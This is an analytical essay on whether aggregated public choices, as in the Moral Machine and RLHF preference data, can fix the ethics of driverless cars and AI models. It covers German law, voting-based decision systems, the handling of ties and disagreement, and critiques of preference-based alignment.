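Germany's 2017 commission recommended that distinctions by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution be "strictly prohibited" in unavoidable accidents. In 2021 the legislature put the principle into the Road Traffic Act, which requires a driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. A car programmed to spare the young would break this law no matter how many Germans wanted it.

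Large majorities spare the young when they have only two answers, which makes the German law that age may not count look very unpopular. But the forced choices asked people whom to spare if age counts, and did not ask whether age should count. Support for ignoring age depends so much on the wording that a poll of Germans could find majority support for the law or majority opposition. A minister should distrust either result until polls that describe the same rule in several ways have also found it.

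The case for the law rests on an equal right to protection, not on such percentages. If everyone has that right, a majority cannot vote it away for the old, just as it could not for an ethnic minority. This argument assumes that age resembles ethnicity in the relevant way. There is reason to doubt that, because people who live long enough are both young and old, so a rule that favors the young may treat everyone alike over a whole life. But having been favored sixty years ago will not protect an old person whom the car hits now. Choice data cannot settle this disagreement, though a government can learn from them that it will have to explain its answer.

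The ban on personal distinctions does not settle whom the car should hit. Savulescu and colleagues report that the German commission forbade cars to change course and sacrifice uninvolved people, but did not require equal chances of survival. Someone who supports the ban may still object to that rule, so researchers would have to ask about it separately.

### Letting models of voters decide

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), including several of the Moral Machine's creators, go beyond consulting the public. They used the website's data to build a program that can choose between accidents. They argue that because there is no agreed list of correct ethical principles, a machine can use society's combined opinions as an approximation. They would apply the program only if neither technical ways of avoiding the accident nor relevant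 legal rules settled the matter.

Their data consisted of 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors. The system works in four steps:

1. **Collection.** Visitors choose between pairs of outcomes. The system describes each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of girls or executives involved, whether they are passengers, and whether they are crossing legally.
2. **Learning.** The system estimates a weight for each feature from each visitor's choices. An outcome's average utility is the sum of its features multiplied by these weights.
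3. **Summarization.** The system averages the weights of all visitors, because a car has no time to consult a million models in an emergency.
4. **Aggregation.** In an emergency, the car calculates the average utility of each available outcome and chooses the highest.

The learning step assumes that utilities vary randomly around their averages. If *β* stands for a visitor's weights, and *x* and *z* for the features of two outcomes, the probability that the visitor prefers *x* is:

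*P*(*x* over *z*) = Φ(*β* · (*x* − *z*))

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The system looks for the weights that make the visitor's actual choices most probable.

The last step involves no election, and Noothigattu and colleagues proved that none is needed. Under their model, the option with the highest average utility wins or ties for first under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option lose because it gained support. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions.

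Noothigattu and colleagues also tested the shortcut of averaging the individual models into one. The averaged model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models in 98.2 percent of test cases with two outcomes and 95.1 percent with ten. This is good evidence that averaging loses little information, but it does not show that visitors would accept the decisions. The researchers say they do not know what the 1.3 million people would have chosen collectively.

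People with no settled preference affect every step. During collection, they must pick an outcome, and the system stores their pick like any other choice. Visitors also choose between outcomes that describe who is in the accident, so they cannot vote for a procedure such as choosing at random.

In the learning step, the system infers how strong a visitor's preferences are from how consistently the visitor chooses. It assumes the same amount of noise in everyone's choices, so consistent visitors get large weights and erratic ones get small weights. A visitor who clicks at random therefore has little systematic influence. But a visitor who has no preference and always breaks the tie in favor of the younger group looks the same as one who is deeply committed to saving the young.

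Each visitor also makes only about 14 choices, but there are 23 weights to estimate, so many different sets of weights can fit the same person's answers. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 may be too few. In simulations with 20 voters, the learned models picked the right winner 84 percent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92 percent with 100. Later work improved predictions by assuming that visitors' weights come from a common distribution, which in effect uses other people's choices to estimate what one person's answers leave undetermined. If other people followed a cue, the model will attribute it to that person too.

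Averaging the fitted models can overrule a majority. Suppose sparing the younger group scores 0.2 higher than sparing the older one in two visitors' models, and 1.0 lower in a third visitor's. The average difference is −0.2, so the car spares the older group even though two of the three visitors favor sparing the younger one. A vote among the fitted models would not reveal the problem, because each model's vote is split between the two groups. The younger group would get 58, 58 and 16 percent of the three votes, an average of 44. This system gives more weight to people who answer more predictably, whereas it can be fair to give more weight to people who care more.

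Aggregation turns a small lead in public preference into a fixed rule. If the public is almost evenly divided over which of two kinds of victim to spare, the car will still kill the same kind every time it must choose between them. Noothigattu and colleagues note that no method can break exact ties while treating all voters and all options alike, so their theory allows several winners, but exact ties will be rare in averages over 1.3 million people.

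Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless or poorly informed visitors to cancel out. They also quote an argument by Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's views can average out "idiosyncratic moral mistakes". Both points apply to errors that differ from person to person, but not to errors that arise when most undecided people follow the same cue.

Changing the voting rule would not help either. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the method to other ways of defining the better option, including one based on majority preference, and finds that many well-known voting rules still select the same outcome. The paper treats this agreement as a justification for the outcome, but all the rules start from the same fitted preferences, so their agreement cannot show whether the questions were good. The paper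 also warns that people might lie about their preferences or vote several times.

The approach is more convincing in a smaller setting. Some of the same researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, on a system for deciding which organization should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models predicted their choices with about 90 percent accuracy. These people knew the work and would be affected by the results, so much of Harris's complaint about uninformed preferences does not apply to them.

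Designers can also limit the influence of choice data. Freedman and colleagues used 289 people's answers about eight types of kidney patient only to break ties between plans that matched the maximum number of patients with donors. Designers still need to interpret the weights derived from such answers carefully. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if people choose a young patient over an old one 90 percent of the time, that does not mean society values the young patient nine times as much.

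### How AI training records ties and disagreement

Developers of language models also collect forced choices, though usually about text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same request, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common assumption about the people making the comparisons, which is that their probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its utility. For responses A and B with rewards *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ, this gives:

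*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)))

If 60 percent of the comparisons favor A, the best-fitting difference in reward is about 0.41. Like any two-option result, that number cannot be used to distinguish a group split 60 to 40 from a mostly indifferent one. Training a model to give everyone A would fail two people in five in the split group but harm nobody in the mostly indifferent one.

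Letting people decline to choose helps only if the training data preserve their answers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), people compared short clips of a simulated robot or a video game, and could call the clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them.

| What people reported | What the system stored | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
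| One clip is better | Full weight on that clip | How much better it is |
| The clips are equally good | Half the weight on each | Whether people were indifferent or disagreed |
| They cannot compare the clips | Nothing | That anyone saw the pair |

Under this method, two people who both call the clips equal affect training in exactly the same way as two people who choose opposite clips. Someone who finds the comparison impossible has no effect. The method was reasonable for judging whether a simulated robot had done a backflip. It suits moral questions less well, because "I can't compare these" may be a considered view that the values involved do not fit on one scale.

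In current preference data, people often disagree for reasons other than carelessness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced disagreements between people comparing the same responses to several sources, including vague requests, different tastes in style, and different views about when a model should refuse. They found that standard reward models could not distinguish a unanimous preference from a narrow majority. Adding abstentions to the training data does not fully solve this problem, because the models in *Who Gets the Kidney?* that were trained on people's decisions to flip a coin often chose to flip at the wrong times.

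Researchers could learn more by keeping each person's answer and asking a follow-up question. If someone calls two responses equal, a small improvement to one should make the person prefer it. If it doesn't, the person may have found the responses hard to compare rather than equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend models that can represent such cases, for example by giving an option a range of values or several scores instead of a single number.

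Comparing a response with a written rule avoids part of the problem because people no longer have to say which response they like. OpenAI describes this kind of check for an evaluation of how well models follow its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. People label sample responses as compliant or noncompliant, and researchers check whether an automated grader assigns the same labels. When the labels differ, a reviewer looks for an error in the scoring guide, the grader's interpretation or the human label. That makes sense when the rule is clear. If the rule is ambiguous, two careful readers can disagree without either making an error, and none of those three categories covers such a disagreement.

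### Preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether better preference data would be enough to align an AI. They describe a group of views as "preferentist": these views treat people as approximate maximizers of their preferences, treat maximizing expected utility as the standard of rationality, and define alignment as satisfying the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. Calling a language model aligned because its choices resemble the Moral Machine averages assumes this definition of alignment.

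One of their objections is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are an incomplete record of a person's values. Preferences also change with time and context. Expected utility theory explains how to pursue a set of preferences but not which preferences are acceptable, so a bigot with coherent preferences would satisfy it.

Choices alone may not even be enough to determine what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that the same behavior could come from a person who pursues their preferences or from one who consistently acts against them. The second explanation is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption about people that cannot be inferred from their choices.

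Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align each AI system with the standards appropriate to its role. A general assistant should behave as a good assistant would, and a system that allocates organs should follow different standards. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still consider learning from preferences useful for narrow tasks where people are willing to put the relevant values on a single scale. Distributing donated food might be such a task, but choosing whom a car should kill probably isn't.

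A defender of preferences can reply that somebody still has to find out which standards people would accept, and that asking them to choose between two draft rules has every problem of forced choice. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that norms make surveys unnecessary. But negotiation, unlike a two-option survey, lets people reject both drafts, propose a third and explain why.

Another reply is to count only the preferences that people would have if they were informed and had time to reflect. That would exclude many quick clicks and some prejudices. But these preferences are harder to observe, since someone has to predict the result of the reflection, and the prediction could reproduce the developer's own views. Defenders can add that "a good assistant" is vague, so developers will need people to judge examples of good and bad behavior. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who say they do not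 offer a decisive argument for any single thesis, could accept this, because their objection is to treating those judgments as the final authority.

OpenAI's current stated target combines parts of both positions. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, reorganizes the Spec around underlying values so that models can use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists these values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

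The five values describe a target closer to what a particular person wants, within limits the company has set, and none of them is agreement with an average of public choices. The Spec also distinguishes between immediate and considered wishes. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model should help the user think about whether to send it, but should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

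The Spec describes an aim, and OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Moral dilemma studies have the same weakness when they test only easy cases, because a person or a model can answer them all correctly without revealing how they would weigh one value against another.

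OpenAI is also asking the public where they disagree with how it has balanced the values. The way it collects the replies will affect what it learns. If it offered two versions of a rule and counted votes, it would learn which version is more popular, but not whether people would rather leave the decision to the user, or had no opinion before OpenAI asked.
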